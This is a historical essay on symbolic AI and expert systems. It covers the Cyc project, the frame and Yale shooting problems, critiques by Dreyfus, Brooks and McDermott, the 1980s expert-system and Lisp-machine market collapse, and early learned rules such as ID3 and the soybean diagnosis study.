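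The plan for Cyc was to work through a one-volume encyclopedia and enter both what the articles stated and what a reader had to know to understand them. Two sentences that McCarthy suggested show how much a reader has to know: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To make the same inference, Cyc needed entries stating that people react only to events they know about, that nobody can be in two places at once, that famous people's deaths become widely known, and that an old enemy would take an interest.

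Lenat and colleagues counted about 30,000 articles, mostly one paragraph long, and assumed that one person could enter a paragraph a day. They therefore estimated the work at about 150 person-years, spread over roughly a decade. In 1985 each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries, but they expected this to fall to one new entry for every ten articles.

*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported that a person-century of work had produced about a million hand-written assertions covering 100,000 concepts. They included "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Some assertions replaced many others. One is that any two professions are more or less separate unless one is a specialisation of the other. With a thousand professions, it replaces about half a million statements such as "surgeons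 are rarely masons".

The Cyc team had also given up certainty factors, because dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and some adjusted the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. Most assertions were now treated as true by default, and Cyc compared the arguments for and against a conclusion. The team had divided the assertions into contexts because some hold only in certain situations. For example, people can see one another's noses in a lit room but not in total darkness.

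Slow inference was a lasting difficulty. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains that general inference becomes far too slow in a language that can express nearly anything people say, such as a statement about what Israel believes the U.S. wanted. Most symbolic systems settle for a simpler language. Cyc kept the expressive one and added many specialised inference programs, each fast at one kind of problem.

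### What became of Cyc

Lenat expected that after enough hand-written knowledge Cyc would be able to read texts and learn by itself. He called this priming the pump.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | most of a one-volume encyclopedia entered in about ten years | by 1995 the team was entering the unstated knowledge behind texts instead |
| about 1990 | 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, enough for Cyc to learn mainly by reading | about a million assertions in 1995, still mostly entered by hand |
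| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | about 30 million by the early 2020s |

In 2016 Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). By then his company, Cycorp, and a partner were selling applications. One helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies from requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and showed the reasoning behind each choice. According to published figures, Cyc took about 2,000 person-years of work, 13 times the 1985 estimate, and cost around $200 million.

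After Lenat died in 2023, people who admired him disagreed about what his Cyc project had achieved. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, judged it "neither a success nor a failure". He thought Lenat had picked the right problem, and that the main obstacle for other researchers was that Cyc was proprietary. In the same piece Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University who had used Cyc's representations for decades, called it the first demonstration that symbolic methods could capture significant portions of common sense. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later at Google, credits it in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* with widely used techniques for representing context and reasoning at scale. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called it a "magnificent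 experiment" but had never managed to use it.

These tributes are better evidence of Cyc's influence than of its performance. Cycorp did not publish results on the tests that other groups used to compare their systems, so outsiders can't tell how much Cyc's common sense improved any application. The forecasts are easier to judge, because Cyc passed 10 million assertions without starting to learn mainly by reading. Lenat's 1995 warning that the number of assertions mattered little was reasonable, but it left no clear point at which the project would have failed.

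One of Lenat's premises has turned out to be wrong. In 1995 he argued that statistics could not determine who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", or when "feared" is replaced with "advocated". Language models trained on text now do this routinely. Lenat accepted much of this by the end of his life. He and Marcus listed errors made by 2023 chatbots and proposed combining such models with a system like Cyc, which can trace a conclusion back to its sources.

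### The frame problem

Common sense also includes knowing what stays the same. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, described actions in a logic called the situation calculus, in which facts that can change are true or false in a particular situation, and an action leads from one situation to the next. To prove from their axioms that one person could telephone another, they had to add that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

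Suppose a household robot can open the door, switch on the light, pick up a cup and fill the cup. Four properties of its world can change: whether the door is open, the light is on, the robot is holding the cup and the cup is full. Each action changes one property, so four axioms describe all the effects. But filling the cup doesn't open the door, switch off the light or make the robot drop the cup, and each of these facts needs its own axiom. That makes 12 axioms about what doesn't change. With 100 actions, 1,000 properties and two effects per action, there would be 200 axioms about effects and 99,800 about what stays the same.

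Planner dealt with the frame problem by withdrawing facts when the world changed, which works for a program that updates a single list. But McCarthy and Hayes wanted a logical description that a program could also use to reason about the past, or about situations it only partly knew.

A natural solution is a single default rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Ordinary logic can't express this, because adding a premise never cancels a conclusion. From around 1980 several researchers developed nonmonotonic logics, where a new premise can cancel one. A program can conclude that a bird flies, then withdraw the conclusion when given the fact that the bird is a penguin. People often write instructions as general rules with exceptions. Gaines mentions a 1991 experiment in which this proved the most natural form for encoding an oil company's procedure manual. When applied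 to actions, the logic treats every change as an exception and accepts only descriptions of events with as few exceptions as possible.

### The Yale shooting problem

In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University (not the John McDermott behind XCON) published a simple case that defeated this approach. Fred is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at him. Under the axioms, loading the gun makes it loaded, and shooting a loaded gun at Fred kills him. Everything else stays the same by default. The obvious conclusion is that Fred dies, but the axioms allow two courses of events.

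| Action | Expected course | Unexpected course |
|---|---|---|
| load | the gun is loaded | the gun is loaded |
| wait | nothing changes | the gun becomes unloaded |
| shoot | Fred dies | nothing changes |
| Exceptions to the default | one: Fred stops being alive | one: the gun stops being loaded |

Each course of events contains one exception, and removing it introduces the other. The logic therefore supports only the conclusion that either Fred dies or the gun somehow becomes unloaded. Hanks and McDermott found the same result in the three leading nonmonotonic logics. *Causality, Modality and Explanation* (2008) explains that counting the changes differently doesn't help, because neither set of changes contains the other.

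Researchers soon proposed repairs, such as preferring descriptions in which changes happen as late as possible. This keeps the gun loaded while the gunman waits. But if a driver parks a car and finds it gone two days later, the same preference implies that the thief took it just before the driver came back. Andrew Baker found a better repair in 1989, but it needs extra axioms to work, according to *Reasoning about Action* (2011).

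### Reiter's solution

Raymond Reiter, a logician at the University of Toronto, returned to ordinary logic in 1991. He combined earlier ideas into what he called successor state axioms, one for each changeable property. Each axiom has the same form: the property holds after an action if the action makes it hold, or if it held before and the action doesn't end it. For the shooting example, the axioms are:

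- The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action is loading, or the gun was loaded before and the action is not shooting.
- Fred is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before, and the action is not shooting with a loaded gun.

After loading, the gun is loaded. Waiting isn't shooting, so the gun stays loaded, and Fred then dies. The unexpected course contradicts the axiom about the gun. The household robot needs four axioms instead of 16, and the larger example needs 1,000 instead of 100,000. The program must also know which names refer to different actions, so it can tell that waiting isn't shooting.

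The solution assumes that the axioms list every way in which a property can change. In its simple form, it also excludes general constraints, such as the rule that if one block is on another, the second isn't on the first, as *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* points out. If many actions affect the same property, its axiom becomes long and hard to read, according to *A Hierarchical Situation Calculus*.

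Reiter had solved the technical problem of stating concisely what actions leave unchanged. By then, philosophers were using the name "frame problem" for the broader question of how anyone knows which facts to reconsider after an event. Reiter's solution assumes that the list of changes is complete. That is harmless in a puzzle about a gun, but to describe cooking this way, someone would have to list everything that can spoil a sauce.

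### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT and then at Berkeley, had argued since 1965 that no such list could be complete. The AI community was mostly hostile, and he recalled that colleagues did not dare be seen having lunch with him. His books *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and *Mind over Machine* (1986, with his brother Stuart) contain two arguments, one of which concerns skill.

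1. Beginners follow rules. A learner driver, for example, changes gear at a set speed.
2. With experience, people stop applying the rules and respond directly to the whole situation, which they see as similar to ones they have handled before.
3. When an interviewer asks experts for their rules, they fall back on the ones they learned as beginners.
4. An expert system built from these rules will therefore be competent at best, and never expert.

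As evidence for the second step, the brothers had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the adding left him little attention for analysing the position.

Simon replied that intuition is recognition. He and William Chase had estimated in 1973 that a chess master recognises roughly 50,000 patterns of pieces. On his view, a pattern triggers a stored response without the master being aware of it, much as the conditions of a production rule trigger its action. Kaplan's performance fits this account as well as it fits Dreyfus's. But if Simon was right, experts still can't state the rules they use, which made it hard to build a program from interviews.

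The fourth step is too strong. MYCIN chose drugs about as well as Stanford's specialists, even though its rules came from interviews. And even if human experts don't calculate, a machine may reach their level by calculating, as Deep Blue did in chess.

Dreyfus's other argument is about relevance.

1. Which facts matter depends on the situation. Someone betting on horses looks at age, past results and the jockey, but on a given day it may matter more that the horse is allergic to a plant beside the track, or that the jockey has quarrelled with the owner.
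2. Any fact might matter in some situation, so nobody can list the relevant ones in advance.
3. A program could use rules for deciding what is relevant, but those rules would apply only in certain situations, and it would need further rules to recognise these, and so on without end.
4. People escape this regress because they always find themselves in some situation already, with a body, needs and a culture that make certain things stand out. Dreyfus held that this background is not a set of stored facts.
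5. A program that has only facts and rules will therefore lack it, however many it has.

Lenat argued that the regress stops in practice. When specific knowledge fails, people fall back on more general knowledge, and the most general layer is large but finite, so someone should write it down. McCarthy argued that AI could represent what people know about a situation without copying the way they know it, by making contexts and defaults part of the logic. Neither approach produced a program that could pick out what matters across everyday life, which supports Dreyfus's case against hand-written rules. Language models weaken his further claim that this ability requires a body and needs, because they have learned from text to pick out relevant facts in a great many situations.

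### Brooks on perception and action

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that AI researchers had removed the hard part of the problem before they started. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) he described a program that stores the facts that a person can sit on a chair and stand on one to reach a banana. The program can work out how to get the banana. But a real room contains no symbol for a chair, only light and shadow falling on objects of many shapes, and the programmer has already decided which objects are chairs and what matters about them.

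Brooks supported this with an argument from evolution. Life took more than three billion years to produce animals that see and move well, while human beings have existed for perhaps two and a half million years and writing for about five thousand. He inferred that reasoning and language are fairly simple once an animal can perceive and act. He therefore built robots in layers, each connecting sensors directly to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another made it head for places it could see in the distance. The robots avoided the frame problem because they had no central model of the world to update when something changed, and instead sensed their surroundings again.

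This worked impressively for moving around. A robot called Herbert wandered through the laboratory's untidied offices collecting empty drink cans, whereas Shakey had needed specially prepared rooms. The argument from evolution is weaker, because how long an ability took to evolve need not match how hard it is to engineer.

Supporters of symbolic AI objected that much of what people do depends on things they can't currently see. McCarthy argued that a robot that only reacts to its inputs can't deal with important things nobody can observe directly, such as another person's intentions or what happened yesterday. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh made a similar point in his 1991 reply, *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* Robot designers mostly combined the two approaches, using fast reactions for steering and a slower planner with an explicit model for deciding where to go.

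### Drew McDermott's change of mind

The most damaging criticism of the logical approach came from one of its own researchers, Drew McDermott, who had helped to invent nonmonotonic logic. For years he had shared McCarthy and Hayes's aim of writing down what people know about the world as logical axioms and worrying about programs later. Hayes, for example, had written axioms for how liquids flow, spill and fill containers. In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), McDermott explained why he no longer believed in this approach.

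Without a program, the only way to test a set of axioms is to see whether the right conclusions follow from them, so writing the axioms first makes sense only if a large part of ordinary thinking is deduction. McDermott concluded that it isn't. A mechanic who decides that a car has a flat battery because the engine won't turn over hasn't deduced this, since a broken starter motor could also be the cause. Planning isn't deduction either, because several plans may achieve the same goal and the planner has to choose one. Nonmonotonic logic was meant to extend deduction to such cases, but the shooting problem had shown that researchers could not predict what their own axioms implied. McDermott concluded that nobody can decide what knowledge to write down without also working out the program that will use it.

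The journal printed the article with replies from many of the people it criticised. Their main answer was that logic is a way to state precisely what a program's data mean, however the program reaches its conclusions. The mechanic's guess isn't a deduction, but it relies on statements about batteries and engines that are true or false, and a program that contains false ones will guess badly. Kowalski's separation of logic from control rests on the same idea.

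Reiter's solution later weakened one of McDermott's examples by showing that ordinary deduction was enough for the shooting problem. It did not help with diagnosis or choosing between plans, where McDermott's argument was strongest. Lenat also moved away from proof, although he never gave up on writing down common sense. By 1995 Cyc reached its conclusions by weighing arguments for and against them, and Lenat wrote that the team had knowingly sacrificed completeness of inference to make the system more expressive and efficient.

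## What made the expert-system market boom and then collapse?

Companies and governments were spending heavily on expert systems while researchers argued about logic and common sense. Gaines reproduces a 1985 projection that yearly sales of AI products and services would rise from $719 million to $4.2 billion by 1990. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, puts actual sales at only about $400 million. The two figures probably count different things, since $400 million is less than the projection's starting point. Phillips also warns that even reputable magazines disagreed about the industry's size. Still, the market fell far short of what investors expected.

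### Why so much money arrived

Digital kept expanding XCON, which gave other companies a reason to invest in expert systems, and MYCIN gave journalists an impressive example from medicine. Much of the urgency came from Japan, where the Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981 and began work in 1982, with a ten-year plan and a reported budget of $850 million. Earlier generations of computers had differed mainly in their electronic parts, from vacuum tubes to microchips. The fifth would use logical inference, of the kind Prolog makes, as its basic operation, with many processors making inferences at the same time. The planners hoped it would run programs that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like people.

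In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a book about Japan's challenge to American computing. Phillips says they wrote it to scare readers into action, and that it drew money into AI research. Feigenbaum had a financial interest in the subject because he had co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which sold expert-system software.

In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative to develop military products, including a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system. By 1985 it had spent about $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. Britain's Alvey Programme also started in 1983, ten years after the Lighthill report, with about £350 million for knowledge-based systems, chips, software engineering and speech technology. American companies had also formed the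 research consortium in Austin that paid for Cyc.

Private investors joined in. Symbolics, which made computers for AI programs, raised more than $70 million in venture capital over the decade, and its rival Lisp Machines Inc. raised about $40 million. General Motors, Ford and Procter & Gamble bought stakes in expert-system firms. In 1985 more than 7,500 people went to the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Los Angeles, where Gaines remembers thousands of them trying to get into theatres that held 500 or fewer. Some buyers were more afraid of missing out than convinced. In a 1986 study for the accountants Coopers & Lybrand, most financial executives were unenthusiastic about expert systems, but many said they could not risk staying out.

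A few observers were cautious from the start. Chang (1983), writing with two colleagues at the British consultancy Butler Cox, called expert systems a primitive new technique that would not revolutionise data processing within five years. Butler Cox (1987) later noted that this had been correct. In 1983 its consultants had found only a handful of commercial projects in ordinary businesses, usable mainly by specialists. INPUT (1985), a market-research report, predicted that people would first overrate expert systems and then undervalue them, a cycle that Ada Lovelace had described for new inventions in the nineteenth century.

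### Shells and consultancy

The best-known software vendors were Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group, all founded between 1979 and 1983. Researchers from Stanford and Carnegie-Mellon started all of them except Inference. Their main product was the shell, an inference engine without a knowledge base. IntelliCorp's shell, KEE, cost about $60,000, and Teknowledge's M.1, which ran on a personal computer, cost about $12,000.

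Customers then had to interview their own experts, write the rules and connect the resulting system to their other software. The vendors expected corporate computing departments to manage this after some training, but few could. IntelliCorp sold apprenticeships to its customers, but its own engineers built, or closely helped build, most of the successful KEE systems.

The vendors therefore spent much of their time consulting. In the second half of 1985, Teknowledge earned half its revenue from services and only a quarter from software. At Carnegie Group, custom work brought in 90 per cent of revenue in 1986. Inference's consultants earned all of its profit from 1988 to 1990. A software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost, but a consultancy has to hire more people to earn more money. Venture capitalists had invested in the hope that the vendors would sell copies, and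 they pressed for more products.

Teknowledge's standard demonstration of M.1 was a program that chose a wine to go with a meal. It had about 40 rules, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*, the recollections of a 1980s investment analyst. When the analyst suggested a more serious example, the company said it lacked the resources to build one. The analyst later regretted not paying more attention to this sign of how hard the product was to use.

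| Firm | Main products | Best years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | computers for running LISP | about $116 million in sales in 1986 | cut its staff to 450 after 1988; filed for bankruptcy in January 1993 |
| Teknowledge | the shells M.1 and S.1, consultancy | sold shares to the public in March 1986 at 81 times its yearly earnings | lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million in 1988; had about 50 employees and revenue of $12 million by 2000 |
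| IntelliCorp | the shell KEE, training | raised $9 million from the public in 1983 and $22.7 million in 1985 | made almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million in 1989, its last profitable year |

The sales figure for Symbolics is calculated from its market share, which Phillips gives as 58 per cent of about $200 million.

### What a Lisp machine was

KEE and several other shells first ran on Lisp machines, computers designed for LISP programs. A LISP variable can hold a number at one moment and a list the next, so the system tags each value with its type. An ordinary computer needed several instructions to add two values, because it had to fetch the tags and check that both values were numbers before adding them. A Lisp machine's processor checked the tags while it was adding. LISP programs also create and discard many lists, and the machine had built-in support for finding the discarded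 ones and reusing their memory.

Richard Greenblatt, Jack Holloway and Tom Knight began work on the Lisp machine at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974. Researchers there shared large computers through text-only terminals, and Lisp programs were running out of memory. A Lisp machine gave one person a whole computer with windows, a mouse and a graphical screen. By 1980 other laboratories were asking MIT for copies, and members of the group founded two competing companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). LMI charged about $100,000 for its early machines and had sold only 23 by the end of 1983. Texas Instruments and Xerox later sold Lisp machines too.

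### How ordinary workstations caught up

The number of transistors on an ordinary chip was doubling about every eighteen months, and speed rose with it. If a Lisp machine ran LISP four times as fast as an ordinary workstation at the same price, the workstation would catch up after two doublings, or three years, unless the Lisp machine also improved. Symbolics had to pay for new designs from sales of a few thousand machines, while makers of general-purpose chips could spread the cost over far more sales.

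Companies such as Lucid began selling fast versions of LISP for workstations made by Sun and others. In the mid-1980s, a Symbolics machine cost about twice as much as a comparable Sun. Knight, who had joined Symbolics, thought its machine was much better for getting work done, but the two machines looked similar on a specification sheet. Over six years the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000, and by 1987 almost everyone who wanted one had one. LMI filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987. Xerox closed its Lisp business in 1989, and Texas Instruments stopped selling its machines in 1991.

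Poor management made the decline worse. Symbolics signed ten-year office leases in 1986, expecting to grow, and then could not find tenants for the empty space. At one point it shipped non-working machines to record the sales, then repaired them. But Knight thought the company would probably have struggled even under good managers. By the late 1990s, an ordinary Digital computer could emulate a Symbolics machine in software at about the speed of the original.

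### Connecting to a company's data

Expert systems written in Lisp also fitted badly with the computers that companies already had. Suppose a bank buys a loan adviser that runs on a Lisp machine, but its customers' accounts are in a mainframe database and its programmers work in COBOL. Either a clerk retypes each customer's details, or somebody who knows both systems writes a link between them and updates it whenever the database changes. Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive, and computing departments tried to limit the number of languages and suppliers they dealt with. NASA, one of Inference's first customers, needed a version of the company's shell that ran on a personal computer, and eventually wrote its own.

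Teknowledge announced at the end of 1985 that it would switch to C, a general-purpose language, and the other vendors gradually followed. Firms that had sold mainframe software from the beginning did better. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimates American sales of tools for building expert systems.

| Type of tool | 1988 | 1989 | Cutter's earlier forecast for 1989 |
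|---|---|---|---|
| mid-sized, for personal computers and workstations | 3,500 copies, $23.5 million | 4,500 copies, $30 million | 7,000 copies |
| mainframe | 175 copies, $11 million | 237 copies, $22 million | 400 copies |

Revenue from these tools grew by about half in a year when the Lisp vendors were closing or shrinking. Aion sold the most in the mid-sized group because companies that had chosen its mainframe tool also bought the personal-computer version to learn on. The figures are rough. Cutter, which published a newsletter for expert-system managers and developers, pieced them together from vendors' reports and conversations and called its method less than scientific. Still, they suggest that customers were rejecting particular products more than the idea of rule-based software.

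Sales remained small. The 1985 projection was that expert systems would earn $570 million in 1989, but the tools in the table brought in $52 million that year. Including the cheapest tools would add only a few million dollars, since the most popular, VP-Expert, had a list price of $249 and sold about 30,000 copies that year. The projection may have included services and sales abroad, and neither figure counts what companies spent on their own staff. For example, vendors had no part in a program that set fares at United Airlines. A speaker at a 1984 conference said it earned the airline more than $100 million a year, though *AI memories* assumes this was a slip of the tongue.

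### Who warned of an AI winter?

Drew McDermott, a Yale researcher who later gave up on the logical approach, used the phrase "AI winter" while chairing a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He said some people were already using it. Popular histories say that Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky gave the warning at that meeting, but *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), a transcript of the session, shows that Minsky was not on the panel. Schank, also of Yale, spoke alongside the journalist Mitchell Waldrop, Ron Ohlander of DARPA, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University and John McDermott, who developed XCON.

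Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years. He thought it unlikely, but parts of it came true.

| Worst case in 1984 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail to drive themselves | DARPA cut its spending on AI severely from about 1987 and never received a finished vehicle |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere, and Japan's government stops funding computing | the project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals, but the government went on paying for computer research |
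| Every start-up fails | LMI and Symbolics went bankrupt; the four leading software vendors survived, mostly much changed |
| Large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments and Xerox left the Lisp business, while IBM and Digital went on selling expert-system tools |
| Researchers rename their projects to get money | many did |

Schank was more worried about large companies than about the press. He said they were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, and some of the new staff had only read a book about AI. He feared that when these groups failed to produce much, company presidents would complain to officials at the top of the Defense Department, and research money would dry up. He also described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies and believed that expert systems contained everything an expert knew. When Schank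 explained that nobody could build such a program yet, the developer answered that this was what expert systems were.

Ohlander expected government funding to continue, since programmes were hard to start but tended to keep going once begun. Three years later Jack Schwartz took charge of DARPA's computing office. He regarded expert systems as little more than clever programming, and he cut AI spending to fund technologies he thought more promising. The cuts hurt vendors who relied on the government as both sponsor and customer. Inference suffered less because it had weak ties to the main university laboratories, found DARPA contracts hard to win, and had turned early to customers such as American Express. Carnegie Group was hurt later, in 1992, when it lost its defence business, which had made up 40 per cent of its revenue.

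Strategic Computing did produce one clear success, a program called DART that planned the movement of troops and supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. By some accounts, it repaid everything DARPA had ever spent on AI.

### What the Fifth Generation delivered

The Japanese project met much of its engineering plan. Its researchers built several parallel computers, the largest with hundreds of processors, along with a logic-programming language to run on them and an operating system written in that language. The fastest machines made more than 100 million logical inferences a second, the lower end of the original target. They also wrote applications in subjects such as legal reasoning and genetics, and gave the software away.

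They did not produce machines that could converse, translate or interpret pictures as people do. The plan relied on faster inference to make such abilities possible, but speed doesn't supply the everyday knowledge that Lenat was trying to write down, and an exponential search soon outgrows any gain in speed. As with Lisp machines, ordinary processors improved so quickly that few customers had a reason to buy the special hardware. Other causes suggested in the studies Phillips reviews are excessive expectations, the difficulty of setting up an unfamiliar kind of research centre in Japan, and a lack of enthusiasm among researchers.

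### What became of the systems themselves

The best evidence on commercial expert systems comes from *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995). Gill started from a catalogue of these systems compiled in 1987, when enthusiasm was near its peak. He traced an important group of them by telephone and collected detailed information on each. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. He wrote that the market, expected to reach $4 billion, had turned out to be about a tenth of that size.

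Few of the systems had died because they gave bad answers or cost more than they were worth. Gill found that the most important causes were managerial:

- users did not accept the system
- the company could not keep the people who had developed it
- the system ran into trouble when it passed from developers to maintenance staff
- the organisation's priorities changed

In *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995) advised companies to shape users' expectations, choose their experts more carefully and find out how a system would change people's jobs.

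Gill's study doesn't compare expert systems with ordinary business programs from the same years, so it can't show how unusual the losses were. His starting list probably makes expert systems look better than they were, because a catalogue of commercial applications would leave out most prototypes that never went into service. People may also prefer to blame a reorganisation rather than their own rules.

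*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* is more positive. It found published records of 440 systems in use and described them as indispensable to effective management. But companies rarely publish their failures, and a report written soon after installation can't cover the next five years, so a count of published reports and a follow-up study can both be right.

### Did the technology fail?

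Gill mostly did not find the poor performance and disappointing savings we would expect if expert systems had simply not worked. For example, the company Inference built American Express a program to help staff decide whether to approve unusual credit-card purchases. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months to build, and the savings in staff time alone gave American Express a yearly return of 45 to 67 per cent on its investment.

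But the managerial causes Gill identified are partly technical. A company that loses the author of its payroll program can hire someone else who knows the language. A new maintainer of an expert system must also work out how hundreds of rules affect one another, as XCON's maintainers found. In a comment on *AI memories*, someone who helped move XCON into Digital recalls that adding rules often sent the program into an endless loop, and that finding the cause took hours. The developers eventually gave the rules a kind of clock that forced them to fire in a set order. This is one person's memory many years later, but it fits Digital's decision to make the order of work explicit in RIME.

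The technology also suited some tasks much better than others. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, followed eight systems they had helped build at Nokia. One configured telephone exchanges, and Nokia used it for several hundred deliveries until about 1997, when that business shrank. Another designed cables, but its use stayed limited and mostly experimental because customers wanted more varied cables than its rules could cover, and engineers found its proposals awkward to correct by hand.

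### Overselling and poor integration

Phillips blames the vendors more than the technology. Their founders came mostly from universities and talked to customers about forward and backward chaining instead of the customers' problems. The growth of mainframe tools in 1989 is good evidence for this view, because those tools used much the same inference methods as the failing Lisp products. Nokia had similar trouble with its Lisp program for designing radio circuits, which needed an expensive workstation and never reached many users.

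This explanation accounts for the fall of the Lisp companies better than for the small size of the market. Sales still came nowhere near the forecasts after vendors moved to ordinary computers, because a tool that connected easily to a database did nothing to make experts' knowledge easier to write down. Most systems in use were also modest. In early 1990 Cutter Information Corp. estimated that American companies were using several hundred medium-sized or large systems, and several thousand smaller ones for tasks such as running help desks and diagnosing equipment faults. The smaller systems could be useful and cheap, but they were unlikely to support a multibillion-dollar industry.

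### Absorption under other names

Gaines offers a more favourable interpretation, which he calls the Michie effect after Donald Michie of Edinburgh. People think a problem needs artificial intelligence until someone solves it, and then they see the solution as ordinary software. By 2000 Neuron Data, which made an expert-system shell, had changed its name to Blaze Software and was selling tools for the "business rules" in company databases. These tools were the forerunners of today's business-rule engines. Aion's tool became part of a large software company's range, and Inference sold software for customer call centres. Schank had already observed in 1984 that AI companies' products looked less like AI as the companies learned more about making products.

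Companies that kept using an expert system did not always keep its rules. Nokia's circuit-design program lost its rule-based parts, but engineers were still using its graphical interface, rewritten in C++, more than a decade later. Nokia's project-planning program was meant to automate planning, but users preferred to move the tasks around themselves, and it survived as a tool for displaying and editing schedules. Rules did survive in other products, but counting every descendant of an expert system as a success for rule-based reasoning overstates the number of successes.

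Absorption into other products also happened too late to explain the crash. LMI failed in 1987 and Teknowledge lost $10 million in 1988. Most of the business-rule and call-centre products appeared in the 1990s, after the vendors had failed to sell enough shells and were looking for other products to sell.

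## Why did researchers turn to statistical learning?

When the expert-system market collapsed in the late 1980s, some researchers had already spent a decade or more looking for ways to avoid writing rules by hand. Researchers in different fields took up machine learning at different times, sometimes before it gave better results than rules.

### Decision trees

Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist in Sydney, kept explicit rules but tried to do without the interviews. In *Induction of Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) argued that interviews could not keep pace with the demand for expert systems. His program ID3 starts from cases people have already classified and builds a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next.

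Quinlan's example has 14 Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for some activity and five unsuitable. The program knows the outlook, temperature, humidity and wind for each, and has to decide which to ask about first. It measures the uncertainty of a group in bits. If a fraction *p* of the mornings are suitable and a fraction *q* are not, the uncertainty is −*p* log₂ *p* − *q* log₂ *q*. This is 1 for an even split and 0 for a group with only one kind of morning. For nine and five it is 0.940. Asking about the outlook divides the mornings like this:

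| Outlook | Suitable | Unsuitable | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

The average uncertainty, weighted by group size, is (5 × 0.971 + 4 × 0 + 5 × 0.971) / 14 = 0.694. Splitting on outlook therefore gains 0.940 − 0.694 = 0.246 bits. Humidity would gain 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so ID3 splits on outlook first. It then repeats the calculation within each group. The resulting tree amounts to three rules, none of which uses temperature. A morning is suitable if it is overcast, if it is sunny with normal humidity, or if it is rainy without wind.

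ID3 is a heuristic search. It never reconsiders a question after choosing it, so it can miss a simpler tree, but it could handle up to 30,000 cases with 50 attributes. Westinghouse credited a commercial descendant of ID3 with raising revenue at a nuclear fuel business by more than ten million dollars a year. People still had to choose the attributes, and if two mornings agree on all four but only one is suitable, no tree can classify both correctly.

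### The soybean study

Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky of the University of Illinois directly compared rules based on expert interviews with rules learned from examples. Their 1980 study, reprinted in 1999 as *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*, covered 15 soybean diseases. They wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made a diagnosis. A learning program produced the other set from 290 cases that pathologists had diagnosed.

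The experts' rules used a richer notation, which could give important symptoms more weight than confirming ones. In the rule for downy mildew, mould on the underside of the leaves belongs to a group of conditions that supplies 80 per cent of the score, and early loss of leaves to a group that supplies 20 per cent. The learned rules were plainer. One diagnoses purple seed stain if the leaves are normal and the seeds are abnormal but of normal size. Both sets ran on 340 new cases, with the results that Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, reported in 1983:

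| | Experts' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| first choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| correct disease among those suggested | 96.9% | 100% |
| no diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| average number of diseases suggested | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The often-quoted figures in the top row, 72 against 98 per cent, are accurate, but the experts' rules nearly always included the right disease among their suggestions and mainly failed to rank it first.

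Some of the gap may come from mistakes in writing down what the experts said. Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham tried to reproduce the results around 1990 from an archived copy of the data but could not match the published figures, according to her notes in an e-mail from Bloedorn (1992), *Soybean data explanation*. The data recorded 144 test cases in which the plant had fallen over but had a normal stem, probably because someone had swapped the codes for yes and no. Two of the experts' rules also contradicted the archived cases. The rule for one root rot required less rain than normal, but all ten plants with that disease had received more. Still, those two diseases account for only 20 of the 340 cases, and the learned rules got about 88 more first choices right than the experts' rules.

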